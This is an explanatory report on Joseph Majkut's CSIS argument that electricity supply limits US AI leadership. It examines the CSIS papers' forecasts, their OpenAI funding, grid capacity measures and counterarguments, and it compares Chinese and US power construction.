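# Joseph Majkut on energy as a factor in US–China AI competition

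## Majkut's argument and the electricity terms it depends on

Joseph Majkut heads the program on energy security and climate change at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He took up the post in September 2021 (CSIS, 2021). He trained as a climate scientist, with a doctorate in atmospheric and oceanic sciences from Princeton, and previously worked at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where CSIS says he researched and promoted carbon pricing. Since the start of 2025, he has often written and spoken about the electricity that artificial intelligence needs and how a shortage would affect the US lead in AI.

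Majkut argues that AI needs chips, data and electricity, and that electricity is the scarcest of the three in the United States because companies can get chips faster than they can find the power to run them. Compute (the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centers, used to train and run AI models) therefore grows only as fast as the power supply allows, and a country that cannot supply the power gives up its lead to rivals that can. In CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, Majkut and three co-authors describe electricity as the binding constraint, the economist's term for the input whose shortage limits growth, so that more of the other inputs would not help. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a companion CSIS piece, states the argument most bluntly: "failing to secure energy means surrendering U.S. leadership on AI."

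Majkut is more careful when he writes alone. In *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal*, Majkut (2025) calls electricity "the primary bottleneck constraining AI growth", but he warns only that failure will "slow our ability to compete at the economic frontier", which is much less than surrendering. Proof that power shortages delay American data centers would support this milder claim but not settle the stronger one.

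### The works and who wrote them

Cy McGeady, then a fellow in Majkut's program, set out the first version of the argument alone in CSIS's *Powering the Commanding Heights* in October 2024. He pointed out that the industries both US parties had come to regard as strategic (semiconductors, AI and batteries) all use a great deal of electricity. He concluded that a country that cannot expand its power sector will fail at the rest of its industrial policy too. McGeady treated AI as one case among several and acknowledged that nobody knew how far efficiency gains would offset its growing demand for electricity. The argument did not rank electricity above chips until 2025.

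On 14 January 2025, the day the Biden administration released an executive order on AI infrastructure, Majkut discussed it on a podcast with two colleagues, Gregory Allen and Andrew Schwartz. In the transcript, CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025), Allen, rather than Majkut, calls energy "the big bottleneck" and brings up China as a competitor that "can definitely move fast" in building energy infrastructure. Majkut mostly explains the grid. He comes closest to the thesis when he says that the big technology companies have plenty of money but cannot spend it fast enough to keep up with the technology, and he mentions China only to describe the priorities of the incoming Trump administration.

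The full argument appeared in March 2025 in three CSIS papers, with Majkut as second author of each. McGeady led the Bottleneck paper, with Majkut, Barath Harithas and Karl Smith. The same four, with Smith first, wrote *The AI Power Surge*, and Navin Girishankar, who heads CSIS's Economic Security and Technology Department, joined them as lead author of the Full Stack piece. The Bottleneck paper introduces the scarcity of electricity as its "basic premise" and then describes the power sector. The ranking of constraints comes from *The AI Power Surge*, which models AI growth to 2030 and judges that finance and chip supply look manageable while power poses the most serious challenge. That model includes finance instead of data, one of the three inputs in the slogan.

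The 2 October 2025 episode of CSIS's AI Policy Podcast, *The Energy Cost of AI with Joseph Majkut*, covers the US grid first and reaches the comparison with other countries after an hour and a quarter. Majkut's chapter for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, quoted above, came out late that year and is the only long treatment of the subject he has written alone. Its pages on AI rely heavily on the March papers, so they restate those findings without independently confirming them.

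In 2026 his published work turned to the rules of the grid and who pays for it. In *Large Load Reform*, Majkut, Garcia, Gilchrist and Jaffal examined orders that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, had sent to six grid operators in June. They compared each operator's policies with five criteria and found them plausibly sufficient in only 6 of the 30 cases. The paper mentions a "technological competitive edge" once, as a concern of the Department of Energy, and does not go on to discuss China. In September Majkut published a commentary on transmission between regions with Abhinav Subramaniam and Chelsey Gilchrist, and took part in CSIS's *Powering America*, a discussion of transmission economics with Catherine Hausman. Politico cited him in May in an article headed "Strait's other victim: AI". This 2026 record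 contains little about US–China competition, so the 2025 texts remain the source for his argument.

### OpenAI's support

OpenAI helped pay for the March papers. The Bottleneck paper and *The AI Power Surge* both credit "the generous support of OpenAI". The Full Stack piece credits both OpenAI and general funds of the CSIS department.

OpenAI has a plain interest in the conclusion. It leads Stargate, a $500 billion data center venture with SoftBank and Oracle. CSIS's Power Surge recommends faster permits, federal loan guarantees for nuclear-powered computing sites and public money for the high-voltage lines that such sites need, all of which would benefit OpenAI. A less obvious problem is that the funder's own spending plans help support the paper's forecast. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed near the frontier at a fraction of the usual computing cost,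 and some observers wondered whether the industry still needed so many data centers. Power Surge responds partly by citing Stargate as a sign that demand for compute would keep growing.

The funding does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the demand forecasts and proposed remedies most critically. It is less of a reason to doubt the description of the grid, because federal statistics and grid operators' reports on plant capacity would be the same whoever paid for the papers. McGeady reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 brief funded by the Clean Grid Initiative and CSIS's general funds. But that brief does not support the claim that electricity is scarcer than chips, which was new in 2025. Part of the evidence for future demand is also proprietary data from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chip orders and data center projects, and most readers cannot check it.

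### Power, energy and two kinds of capacity

Much of the debate depends on units that are easy to confuse. Power is the rate at which electricity flows, measured for large facilities in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is the total that flows over a period, usually measured at national scale in terawatt-hours (TWh). A facility that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity consumption, which is an average draw of about 20 GW.

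The March papers do not quite agree on how much electricity new data centers will use. CSIS's Bottleneck estimates that a little over 80 GW of them could consume more than 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running continuously at full capacity would use only about 700 TWh, so the estimate works only if the true capacity is well above 80 GW or if the 80 GW leaves out cooling and other overheads. CSIS's Full Stack gives "well over 400 TWh" for the same quantity of data centers. At 400 TWh, they would be running at not much more than half their capacity. Majkut's thesis holds under either estimate, but the forecasts are less precise than their presentation suggests.

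Nameplate capacity is the most a power plant can produce under ideal conditions. Grid planners have to meet demand at the worst hour of the year, perhaps a winter evening when the sun is down and gas pipelines are under strain, so they use effective capacity, the part of nameplate capacity they can count on when demand peaks. US nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, while demand in 2024 peaked at 745 GW. The gap of more than 500 GW between those two figures overstates how much spare power is available for data centers.

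PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers 13 states and publishes a rating for each kind of plant. It counts nuclear plants at 95 percent of nameplate capacity, coal at 84, gas at 78, onshore wind at 34 and solar at 13. If a utility closes a 1 GW coal plant and opens a 1 GW solar farm, its nameplate capacity stays the same, but its effective capacity falls from 840 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) to 130. It would need about 6.5 GW of solar in total to replace the coal plant's effective capacity. Bottleneck applied PJM's ratings to the whole country and found that effective capacity had stagnated since 2010 and might have shrunk.

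They call this adjustment rough, and it is, because the worst hour differs from place to place and every grid operator has its own ratings. Texas has led the country in adding new plants, especially solar, but most of the state is on a grid that PJM does not run. The method therefore applies its largest discount, the one for solar, to many plants in a region that PJM's rating was not made for. The direction of the adjustment is probably right, since solar panels produce nothing after dark on any grid, but the national result is only a rough estimate.

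### An unusual customer

A load is the electricity that a customer draws from the grid. Large data centers are unusual loads, first because of their size. When FERC considered new rules for large loads, the proposed threshold was 20 MW. *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, a CSIS brief that Majkut wrote with three colleagues, equates that to about 16,500 homes or a big university campus. Data centers now often exceed 200 or 300 MW. At the same ratio, 1 GW would serve about 825,000 homes.

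Majkut's best-known comparison is with the Hoover Dam. Allen had said on CSIS's January podcast that five-gigawatt data centers were coming and that each would need the power of five Hoover Dams, a figure he got from Majkut. Majkut added the qualification "at present water levels". He explained that the dam can produce roughly 2 GW at full capacity, but its operators can now responsibly run it at about 1 GW. Nameplate figures like the dam's 2 GW can therefore mislead readers about how much power is available. In his Aspen chapter, Majkut notes that a large gas turbine produces about 500 MW, so a 5 GW site would need ten, and that the country's largest solar project produces about 700 MW, but little at night.

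A data center also needs a city's worth of power at a single connection, often within a few years. On the podcast, Majkut called such demands "single-point loads". New houses and electric cars add to demand too, but they spread it over thousands of streets, and utilities have long shared the cost of serving them among all customers as a normal part of economic growth. Developers now tend to choose data center locations by speed-to-power, the time a site must wait for its electricity.

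A city's demand for electricity rises and falls over the day and the seasons, while a data center draws close to its maximum around the clock. By Majkut's figures, chips make up roughly 80 percent of a data center's cost, the building 15 percent and power 5 percent, so an owner loses far more from idle chips than from expensive electricity. Data centers therefore run constantly for commercial reasons, not because they physically have to. Majkut and colleagues gave this point more attention in 2026, writing that many data centers can reduce or shift their consumption when given a reason to. But in the FERC proceedings, even some technology firms, including Meta, conceded that most very large data centers show little willingness to cut back.

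On the same podcast, Majkut said the United States "grew the grid by about 8 percent total" over the past 20 years and would need growth of "upwards of 10 percent" over the next five. He must have meant electricity delivered, since nameplate capacity rose by about 15 percent after 2010 alone. Spread evenly, those figures are about 0.4 percent and 1.9 percent a year, so the pace would have to rise almost fivefold.

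Growth of 10 percent in five years is large only by recent standards. The US uses roughly 4,000 TWh a year, so this growth would require about 80 TWh of extra supply annually. According to CSIS, US consumption grew at about that rate between 1982 and 1991, adding some 800 TWh in total, while the industry finished 43 nuclear reactors. *Bottleneck* cites the episode as proof that growth on this scale is achievable. But the power sector has since become a slow-growing system built for reliability, as Majkut described it in January 2025, and a customer who wants a gigawatt or two can expect to wait years for a connection.

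## How a shortage of electricity would limit US AI

When AI companies began asking utilities for very large amounts of power, US electricity consumption had barely grown since 2007. Neither had the supply of dependable plants, so utilities had almost no spare capacity for the worst hours of the year. In CSIS's Bottleneck paper, McGeady, Majkut and their co-authors conclude that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same planning region. They cite supply failures in California in 2020, Texas in 2021 and the Southeast in 2022 as signs that margins had become thin.

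Closing ageing coal plants also limits the electricity available to data centers, because utilities must first use new plants to replace the lost capacity. The United States had 188 GW of coal plants at the end of 2024, more than two-thirds of it at least 40 years old. Many owners have postponed closures, which leaves more new capacity for data centers this decade but delays many replacements until the 2030s.

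Data center developers meanwhile wait for a grid connection, for up to seven years in Northern Virginia. The last step in the argument is that chips sit idle, because, according to *Bottleneck*, hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centers, such as Microsoft and Google) cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own. *Bottleneck* gives no count of idle chips. Its better evidence is what companies will pay to avoid waiting. Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators for its Memphis data center, paying far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant would charge.

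Seven years is the longest wait for power in Virginia, the world's largest data center market, so it is a poor guide to the typical wait elsewhere. Some companies need to be in Virginia for its fiber networks and fast response times, but data centers that train models can go where power is available, and the paper's data show them doing so. Twenty-nine states are due to more than double their data center capacity. Louisiana and Mississippi, which had none, have attracted projects of several gigawatts. Texas connects new power plants quickly and deals with congestion on the lines afterwards. The queue in Virginia therefore limits national compute only if these other places also run short of power.

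### Supplying one dependable gigawatt

For each gigawatt of data centers, a utility would have to build about 1.05 GW of nuclear plants, 1.3 GW of gas, 2.9 GW of onshore wind or 7.7 GW of solar. These figures come from dividing 1 GW by each of the PJM ratings described earlier.

By the same method, a record year of construction may add little dependable supply. In his Aspen chapter, Majkut reports that developers expected to build 32.5 GW of solar, 7.7 GW of wind and 4.4 GW of gas plants in 2025. That is 44.6 GW of nameplate capacity, but only about 10 GW of effective capacity at PJM's ratings.

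This calculation leaves out the 18.2 GW of batteries that developers also planned for that year. If batteries were rated at 50 percent, a figure used only for illustration, they would add another 9 GW and nearly double the total. The calculation also treats each kind of plant as if it worked alone, but utilities combine them. Solar provides cheap power by day, batteries cover the evening, and gas covers long cold spells. The ratings also don't measure how much energy a plant generates over a year. US solar farms average roughly a quarter of their nameplate output, so 7.7 GW of solar would generate almost twice the energy that a 1 GW data center uses, though much of it would come when the data center couldn't use it.

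### The CSIS growth model

In CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, Smith, Majkut, McGeady and Harithas forecast the power AI chips will need by extending recent investment trends to 2030. They estimate how many chips that money would buy as prices fall, then multiply by the power each chip needs. They count chips in H100 equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which they treat as the leading AI chip. They assume that the price of an H100 equivalent falls by 48 percent a year and that its power needs fall from 1,400 watts in 2024 to 249 watts in 2030. They also subtract chips from the total as they wear out over five years.

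Their three scenarios have the investment boom lasting two years, like the dot-com boom; five, like the spread of personal computers; or eight or more, like the industrial expansion of the late nineteenth century. In the highest case, the power drawn by US AI data centers rises from about 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030. In his Aspen chapter, Majkut gives the lowest case as 50 GW, still a twelvefold increase, even though one scenario has the boom ending in early 2025.

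The authors then check whether finance, hardware or power could limit AI. They estimate that interest and depreciation on AI data centers would reach $430 billion a year by 2030, compared with about $7.3 trillion for all US businesses. They also estimate that AI would take between 15 and 50 percent of the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. They judge both the financing and the hardware needs manageable, provided that no war over Taiwan cuts off the chip supply. The power needed, 84 GW, is about as much as the main Texas grid has ever supplied at once.

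The model does not calculate how quickly the power supply could grow, so ranking power as the hardest of the three constraints is the authors' judgement. They reach it by comparing the new demand with existing peaks and listing the obstacles to building. As a share of existing capacity, chips look tighter, since 84 GW is only 11 percent of the national peak. The argument for putting power first depends on how fast each industry can expand, and it is reasonable because chip production has been growing quickly while US effective power capacity has been flat for 15 years.

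The companion papers' conflicting energy totals are probably not a misprint, because each paper gives a growth rate that roughly fits its own total. The Bottleneck paper projects that its 800 TWh will raise national demand by 3 percent a year, while CSIS's Full Stack piece pairs 400 TWh with growth of 2 percent. The lower total would make sense if many sites opened late in the year or ran well below their maximum. Sites running below their maximum would have more room to cut back when the grid is under strain.

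### Whether power is scarcer than chips

The Full Stack piece also contains figures that weaken its own ranking. To reach its 2030 targets, world production of leading-edge chips would have to grow by about 72 to 96 percent every year. The piece reports estimates that the supply of AI chips could grow by 30 to 100 percent, and the top of that range assumes no problems at any stage of production. At 65 percent, the middle of the range, chip supply would miss even the lower target, so chips could hold back growth before power did.

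Chips were still scarce in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, includes a guide to AI chips in *Our latest work*. The guide, updated on 18 November, says demand still exceeds supply. If a lack of power were limiting every project, extra chips would only add to those sitting idle, and companies would have little reason to compete for them. Some companies may be buying early for sites that will get power later, but the shortage fits better with a market in which some projects lack power and others lack chips.

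Maryam Cope's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, a later CSIS paper with no direct sponsor, calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". Cope proposes that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole computing system. But under that formula, doubling efficiency would raise capability as much as doubling the power supply. Power is then a very important input but not strictly a binding constraint, because greater efficiency would still help.

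### The forecasts and the buildout by late 2026

If US AI data centers grew by the same percentage each year from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030, they would reach about 7 GW in 2025 and 11 GW in 2026. The available estimates differ widely, but they do not show the country clearly behind that path. S&P Global reported in August 2025 that Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body, put current US demand from AI at 5 GW and expected more than 50 GW by 2030.

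A later estimate is much larger. Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. If it had the same share of the chips, they would need about 22 GW. Actual use is probably lower, because Epoch multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment, and includes chips that may not yet be running.

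Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In July, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also published by Epoch, that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continued, more than the highest CSIS case. But plans are still well ahead of working sites. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate venture had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, out of more than 9 GW that Epoch projected for 2029.

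Works in Progress, a magazine, reported in June 2026 that the median wait to connect a new power plant to the grid had risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Data centers join a different queue, but these waits delay the supply they need. The Carnegie Endowment found US projects moving faster than those in most other countries, even as limits on the grid and on permits tightened. Growth has so far been rapid despite long queues, which is evidence against the idea that a power shortage has stopped the buildout, but companies might have built considerably more without the queues.

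### Generating power on site

The quickest way around the queue for a grid connection is to get power without using the grid. Bottleneck itself recommends that governments make it easier to build gas plants and data centers as separate private grids. By mid-2026, companies were doing this on a large scale. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft had signed contracts that year for more than 5 GW of generation on its own side of the electricity meter. Google, which had long been reluctant to use gas on site, was installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming.

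These contracts are consistent with the one-for-one rule because they still require new generation for each new data center. But they show that much of the delay comes from the grid connection, which companies can avoid if they pay enough. Works in Progress likewise argues that the United States has no shortage of energy and that the difficulty is connecting new plants and customers.

Equipment supply limits how much power AI sites can generate for themselves. In early 2025 *Bottleneck* warned that a gas plant could take as little as a year to build, but that a company ordering its turbines then would probably not get power until 2030 or later. Fuel cells and smaller generators help somewhat but usually cost more. Contracted capacity also overstates usable power, because contracts count nameplate capacity and an off-grid site needs spare machines in case one fails. Most large AI sites have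 relied on the public grid, which SemiAnalysis calls the main enabler of AI infrastructure so far.

### Using less at peak hours

The Duke University study *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge to the one-for-one rule. Utilities build enough capacity to meet demand in a few extreme hours, so much of it sits unused for most of the year. Across the 22 grid areas in the study, average demand was 53 percent of the peak. A data center that cut its use during the extreme hours could draw on this idle capacity the rest of the time.

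The researchers took hourly electricity demand from 2016 to 2024 in areas that account for 95 percent of the country's peak. They added the same amount of new demand to every hour, then calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep the total below each area's highest past peak for the season. If the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their possible annual consumption, the existing system could serve 76 GW of new demand. It could serve 98 GW if they gave up 0.5 percent, and 126 GW if they gave up 1 percent.

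The required cutbacks look small. At 0.25 percent, customers would have to reduce their use in about 85 hours a year, for an average of 1.7 hours at a time, and in most of those hours they could keep at least half their load running. The total lost consumption equals about 22 hours at full power, which is well worth accepting for a company facing a wait of several years.

But the 76 GW is not ready to use. Norris and colleagues did not model transmission lines, and they warn that the new customers could still overload the network in places. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations states that the study found room for roughly 100 GW without new power supply or upgrades to the delivery network, a reading the researchers explicitly reject. The room is also spread across the country. PJM's share at 0.5 percent is about 18 GW for all 13 of its states, while Bottleneck projects that Northern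 Virginia alone will have 20 GW or more of data centers by 2030, including those already there. On the other hand, the study ignores the reserves that utilities hold above past peaks, so it may understate the room in some places.

CSIS's claim of zero spare capacity is compatible with Duke's 76 GW, because the first refers to the peak and the second to the rest of the year. The one-for-one rule holds for customers who insist on full power at every hour. It is less clear whether data centers will give that up, since many large operators have been reluctant to. Arushi Sharma Frank, a non-resident associate of Majkut's program, blames the planning rules as well. In CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, she explains that planners assume every large customer will draw its maximum at once, and that they cannot give credit for flexibility they cannot verify. She proposes faster connections for data centers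 that accept enforceable cuts. Frank also advises Emerald AI, a company involved in tests of flexible data centers, so she has an interest in the idea.

Joseph Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, made a similar case in April 2026. According to Semafor's *Constellation CEO says US not 'going to win' race with China* (2026), he said most US power plants and lines go unused most of the time, and that managing peak demand would free a lot of capacity. Constellation would profit from selling more power from its existing plants, but the Duke data support his description of the grid.

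### Whether supply will catch up

Some analysts at Epoch AI go further and doubt that power will hold the United States back for long. Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Their article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which publishes authors' own views and not necessarily the group's. In his later guide, Ostrovsky says US supply will "probably" keep up. He argues that US generation stayed flat because demand did, and that companies willing to pay for expensive chips will also pay for power. He points out that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

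Higher prices alone cannot end the shortage, because offering more for a turbine does not make the factory deliver it this year. Ostrovsky also accepts that grid connections have been a bottleneck, so he and Majkut disagree mostly about how long the shortage will last. The United States has met faster percentage growth in demand before, which partly supports the optimists. But Rob Gramlich, a power consultant, told Axios (2026) that the system is now far larger, so the amount it must add is "relatively large and possibly unprecedented". McKinsey's *Powering AI* forecasts a short-term shortfall.

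### Better algorithms

The remaining objection is that AI can improve without much more electricity. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability to about a sixth each year. Chips also become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. If both trends hold, the energy needed to train such a model falls more than eightfold in a year.

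This makes the link between electricity supply and AI leadership less direct, since a developer with less power can reach last year's frontier cheaply. But compute still matters. According to Ostrovsky, growth in model size has outweighed efficiency savings, and AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and unreleased models as on the final training run. Finding better algorithms therefore takes a lot of compute too.

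CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* answered an early version of this objection in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap model appeared. It argued that lower costs would make more uses of AI worthwhile and so increase the total demand for compute. Spending since then supports this argument. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, even as its algorithms improved.

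## Chinese and US power construction compared

The United States would lose its lead in AI to a power shortage only if a rival could supply its own data centers faster. Majkut sees China as that rival, though he makes few direct comparisons in his 2025 texts. CSIS's Bottleneck paper reports that China built 27 nuclear reactors over a decade and had 23 more under construction, while the United States built two. In his Aspen chapter, Majkut compares industrial electricity prices ($84 per megawatt-hour in the US in June 2022, $62 in China) and carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour (384 grams in the US, 560 in China).

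### Reactors and carbon

China has since extended its lead in reactors. *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (US Energy Information Administration, 2026) counts 60 working reactors there in May 2026 and 36 under construction, almost half of all reactor construction worldwide. Between 2012 and 2021, Chinese companies took six years on average to build a reactor, compared with about nine worldwide. They use standard designs and build in batches of six to ten.

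China's reactor construction is good evidence that it can finish large, difficult projects quickly, but weak evidence about its ability to supply power for AI. China added only 1.1 GW of nuclear capacity in 2025, about 0.2 percent of its new capacity that year. Its reactors are along the east coast, while the government steers new data centers towards the north and west. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* notes that official accounts of how those data centers will get clean power leave out nuclear.

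US electricity is less carbon-intensive than China's. Majkut values this advantage because the European Union and others are starting to charge importers for the emissions behind manufactured goods. The advantage may not carry over to AI, because a data center's emissions depend on its own power supply, not the national average. Majkut uses an estimate that gas power emits 486 grams per kilowatt-hour over a plant's life, so a US data center with its own gas turbines emits more per kilowatt-hour than the US grid. China requires new data centers in its national computing hubs to get more than 80 percent of their power from green sources, according to *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026). In Zhongwei, one of the western sites, the share passed 65 percent in 2025.

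### What each country added in 2025

China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, according to official figures in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* (2026). EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) puts US additions at 53 GW, the most since 2002. The US total includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, and excludes the roughly 6 GW of small solar systems that Electrek (2026) reports. China's total excludes batteries and includes small solar. By China's method, the US added about 44 GW, so China added about twelve times as much.

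Nameplate figures flatter China, because pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) shows that solar and wind made up 80 percent of what it added. At the end of the year they accounted for 47.3 percent of the country's capacity but only 22 percent of its electricity, according to the State Council of China (2026). Coal contributed far more dependable supply for its size. Qin, Shearer and Schaepe (2026), in *Built to peak*, count 78 GW of new coal plants, the most in a decade. PJM's ratings, which the CSIS authors applied to the US fleet, give a rough idea of the effective capacity:

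| Plant type | PJM rating | Added in China in 2025 (GW) | Effective capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 13% | 315 | 41 |
| Wind | 34% | 119 | 40 |
| Coal | 84% | 78 | 66 |
| Nuclear | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 513 | 148 |

The table omits about 30 GW of other plants, mainly gas and hydropower, and PJM's ratings suit China even less well than they suit Texas. Still, the adjustment reduces China's additions from more than 500 GW to about 150 GW. The United States does not gain relative to China, because US developers also build mostly solar. The plants they planned for 2025 come to about 10 GW under the same ratings, so China's lead in effective capacity is about fifteen to one. Counting each country's new batteries at an illustrative 50 percent would bring the ratio back to about ten to one.

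Accounting for demand growth narrows the gap much more. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen 2026) reports that China generated 10,600 TWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. Chinese consumption is growing by about 5 percent a year, or some 500 TWh, while Majkut expects US growth of about 80 TWh. China is therefore adding about fifteen times as much dependable capacity to serve about six times as much new demand. Relative to new demand, its lead is roughly 2.4 to one, which is still comfortable but far smaller than the headline figures.

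BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects China to add more than 3,400 GW over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States will add. The Chinese government's plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for 1,500 GW, which would mean building more slowly than in 2025. US developers planned a record 86 GW for 2026, 79 percent of it solar and batteries.

### Idle coal plants and spare capacity

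Much of China's spare capacity to power data centers comes from underused coal plants. Qin and colleagues put the fleet at 1,267 GW and its average use over the past decade at about 51 percent. Each extra percentage point would generate about 111 TWh a year. All computing in China used 196 TWh in 2025, according to figures in Zhao and colleagues' article, so raising the coal fleet's average use by two points would more than cover it. A Chinese research academy expects computing to need 500 TWh by 2030, and the coal fleet could supply that increase by raising its average use by less than three points.

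China built this surplus for reasons other than AI. Officials approved many of the coal plants after the power shortages of 2021 and 2022, which Qin and colleagues attribute mainly to an inflexible grid rather than a lack of plants. Owners also receive payments for each kilowatt they install, even if the plant does little to balance the system. Coal power output fell by 1 percent in 2025 even as the new plants opened, and China's climate target for 2030 leaves little room for it to rise again. The idle plants are useful as backup when supply is tightest, but running them heavily for data centers would conflict with that target.

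Estimates of China's total power surplus depend on what analysts count. David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, told Fortune (2025) that China's reserve margin, the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand, had never dropped below 80 to 100 percent. *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in AI Race* (Murtaugh, 2025) reports a far more conservative forecast from Goldman Sachs of about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030. A longer extract on the website of the brokerage Interactive Brokers equates that to 25 percent of peak summer demand. Goldman's figure is for effective capacity, while Fishman's looks closer to nameplate capacity.

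Even Goldman's 400 GW is not all available to data centers, because every grid needs some reserve. If 400 GW is 25 percent of peak demand, the peak is about 1,600 GW. US grids typically aim for a reserve of at least 15 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). By that standard, China would keep 240 GW in reserve and have 160 GW left to use, almost twice the highest CSIS forecast for US AI data centers in 2030.

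Goldman also says the 400 GW is more than three times the expected demand of all the world's data centers, which it puts at about 120 GW. That comparison is less reliable, because a table in Majkut's chapter includes a McKinsey forecast of 171 to 219 GW for the same year, and Goldman now expects US data centers alone to draw 66 GW in 2027.

### Moving the power and connecting to it

China's best wind and solar sites are in the north and west, thousands of kilometres from the coastal cities that use most of the electricity. China has built 46 ultra-high-voltage lines to carry power over these distances, including four that opened in 2025, and can now send 370 GW between provinces, according to S&P Global. This network lets a surplus in one province serve a shortage in another, which the United States often cannot do. But China also needs the lines more than the US does, because its coal, hydropower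 and renewables are all far from customers, according to CKGSB, a Beijing business school. The lines also fill up, and grid operators turned away 6.6 percent of the country's solar output in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9 percent a year earlier, and about a third of Tibet's, The Daily Star reports.

Fishman calls grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centers, but Zhao and colleagues describe a delay familiar to American developers. A large computing center takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. In the northern city of Datong, computing used about 40 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before and now makes up 26 percent of the load on the local grid. According to Caixin Global (2026), a cluster of gigawatt-scale centers could also cause swings of more than 100 MW within milliseconds.

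Chinese planners avoid some of these delays by choosing sites where power is already available. This probably gives China an advantage in speed-to-power, since the Chinese accounts include no wait like Northern Virginia's seven years. The size of the advantage is hard to judge, though, because Fishman gives a general impression rather than a measured waiting time.

### What cheaper power is worth

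Speed matters much more to a developer than China's lower electricity prices. The Chinese price in Majkut's comparison is 26 percent below the American one, but he puts power at only about 5 percent of a data center's total cost. A US project paying the Chinese price would save about 1.3 percent of its total cost.

The saving is still large in dollars. For a 1 GW data center running all year, a difference of $22 per megawatt-hour comes to about $193 million. But if the same cost split holds from year to year, the owner would lose as much by leaving the chips idle for six days. A one-year wait for a connection would cost about sixty times the annual saving, unless the owner had put off buying the chips.

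The prices date from June 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but newer prices would not change the result much. Zhao and colleagues report that a wind and solar project in Zhongwei will supply data centers at 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about $54 per megawatt-hour. Compared with Majkut's US price, that would save less than 2 percent of the total cost. Any edge that electricity gives China in AI therefore has to come from how much power is available and how soon.

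### Whether surplus power produces AI leadership

China has had more than enough electricity for years, yet it uses less for computing than the United States does. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts US data center demand at 31 GW in 2025. That is about 270 TWh over a year, almost 40 percent more than the 196 TWh used for computing in China. Goldman estimated in an earlier note that the US had 44 percent of the world's data center capacity and China about a quarter.

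Money accounts for part of the difference. *Power Surge*, a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, finds that four leading US technology companies invested 8.5 times as much over five years as seven Chinese ones. Chips are a more persistent limit. US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced American chips, and Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology acknowledges that China still lags in making its own, but he thinks a vast supply of cheap green power can compensate.

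Power can compensate for inefficient chips. Chinese-made AI chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. If they used twice as much, that would add 5 percent to the cost of a data center at US electricity prices and less than 4 percent at Chinese ones, based on Majkut's cost split. A country with spare power can easily handle the extra demand, but it still has to obtain the chips, and extra electricity does not help a factory make more of them.

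Damien Ma, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026), suggests that surplus renewable power is now driving data center construction because Beijing wants data centers to absorb wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste. China's previous energy plan listed data centers as infrastructure to build. The plan released in June 2026 refers instead to "computing power" as a source of demand for the grid to serve, and introduces direct connections between computing sites and renewable plants. The largest data center clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions that waste the most renewable power.

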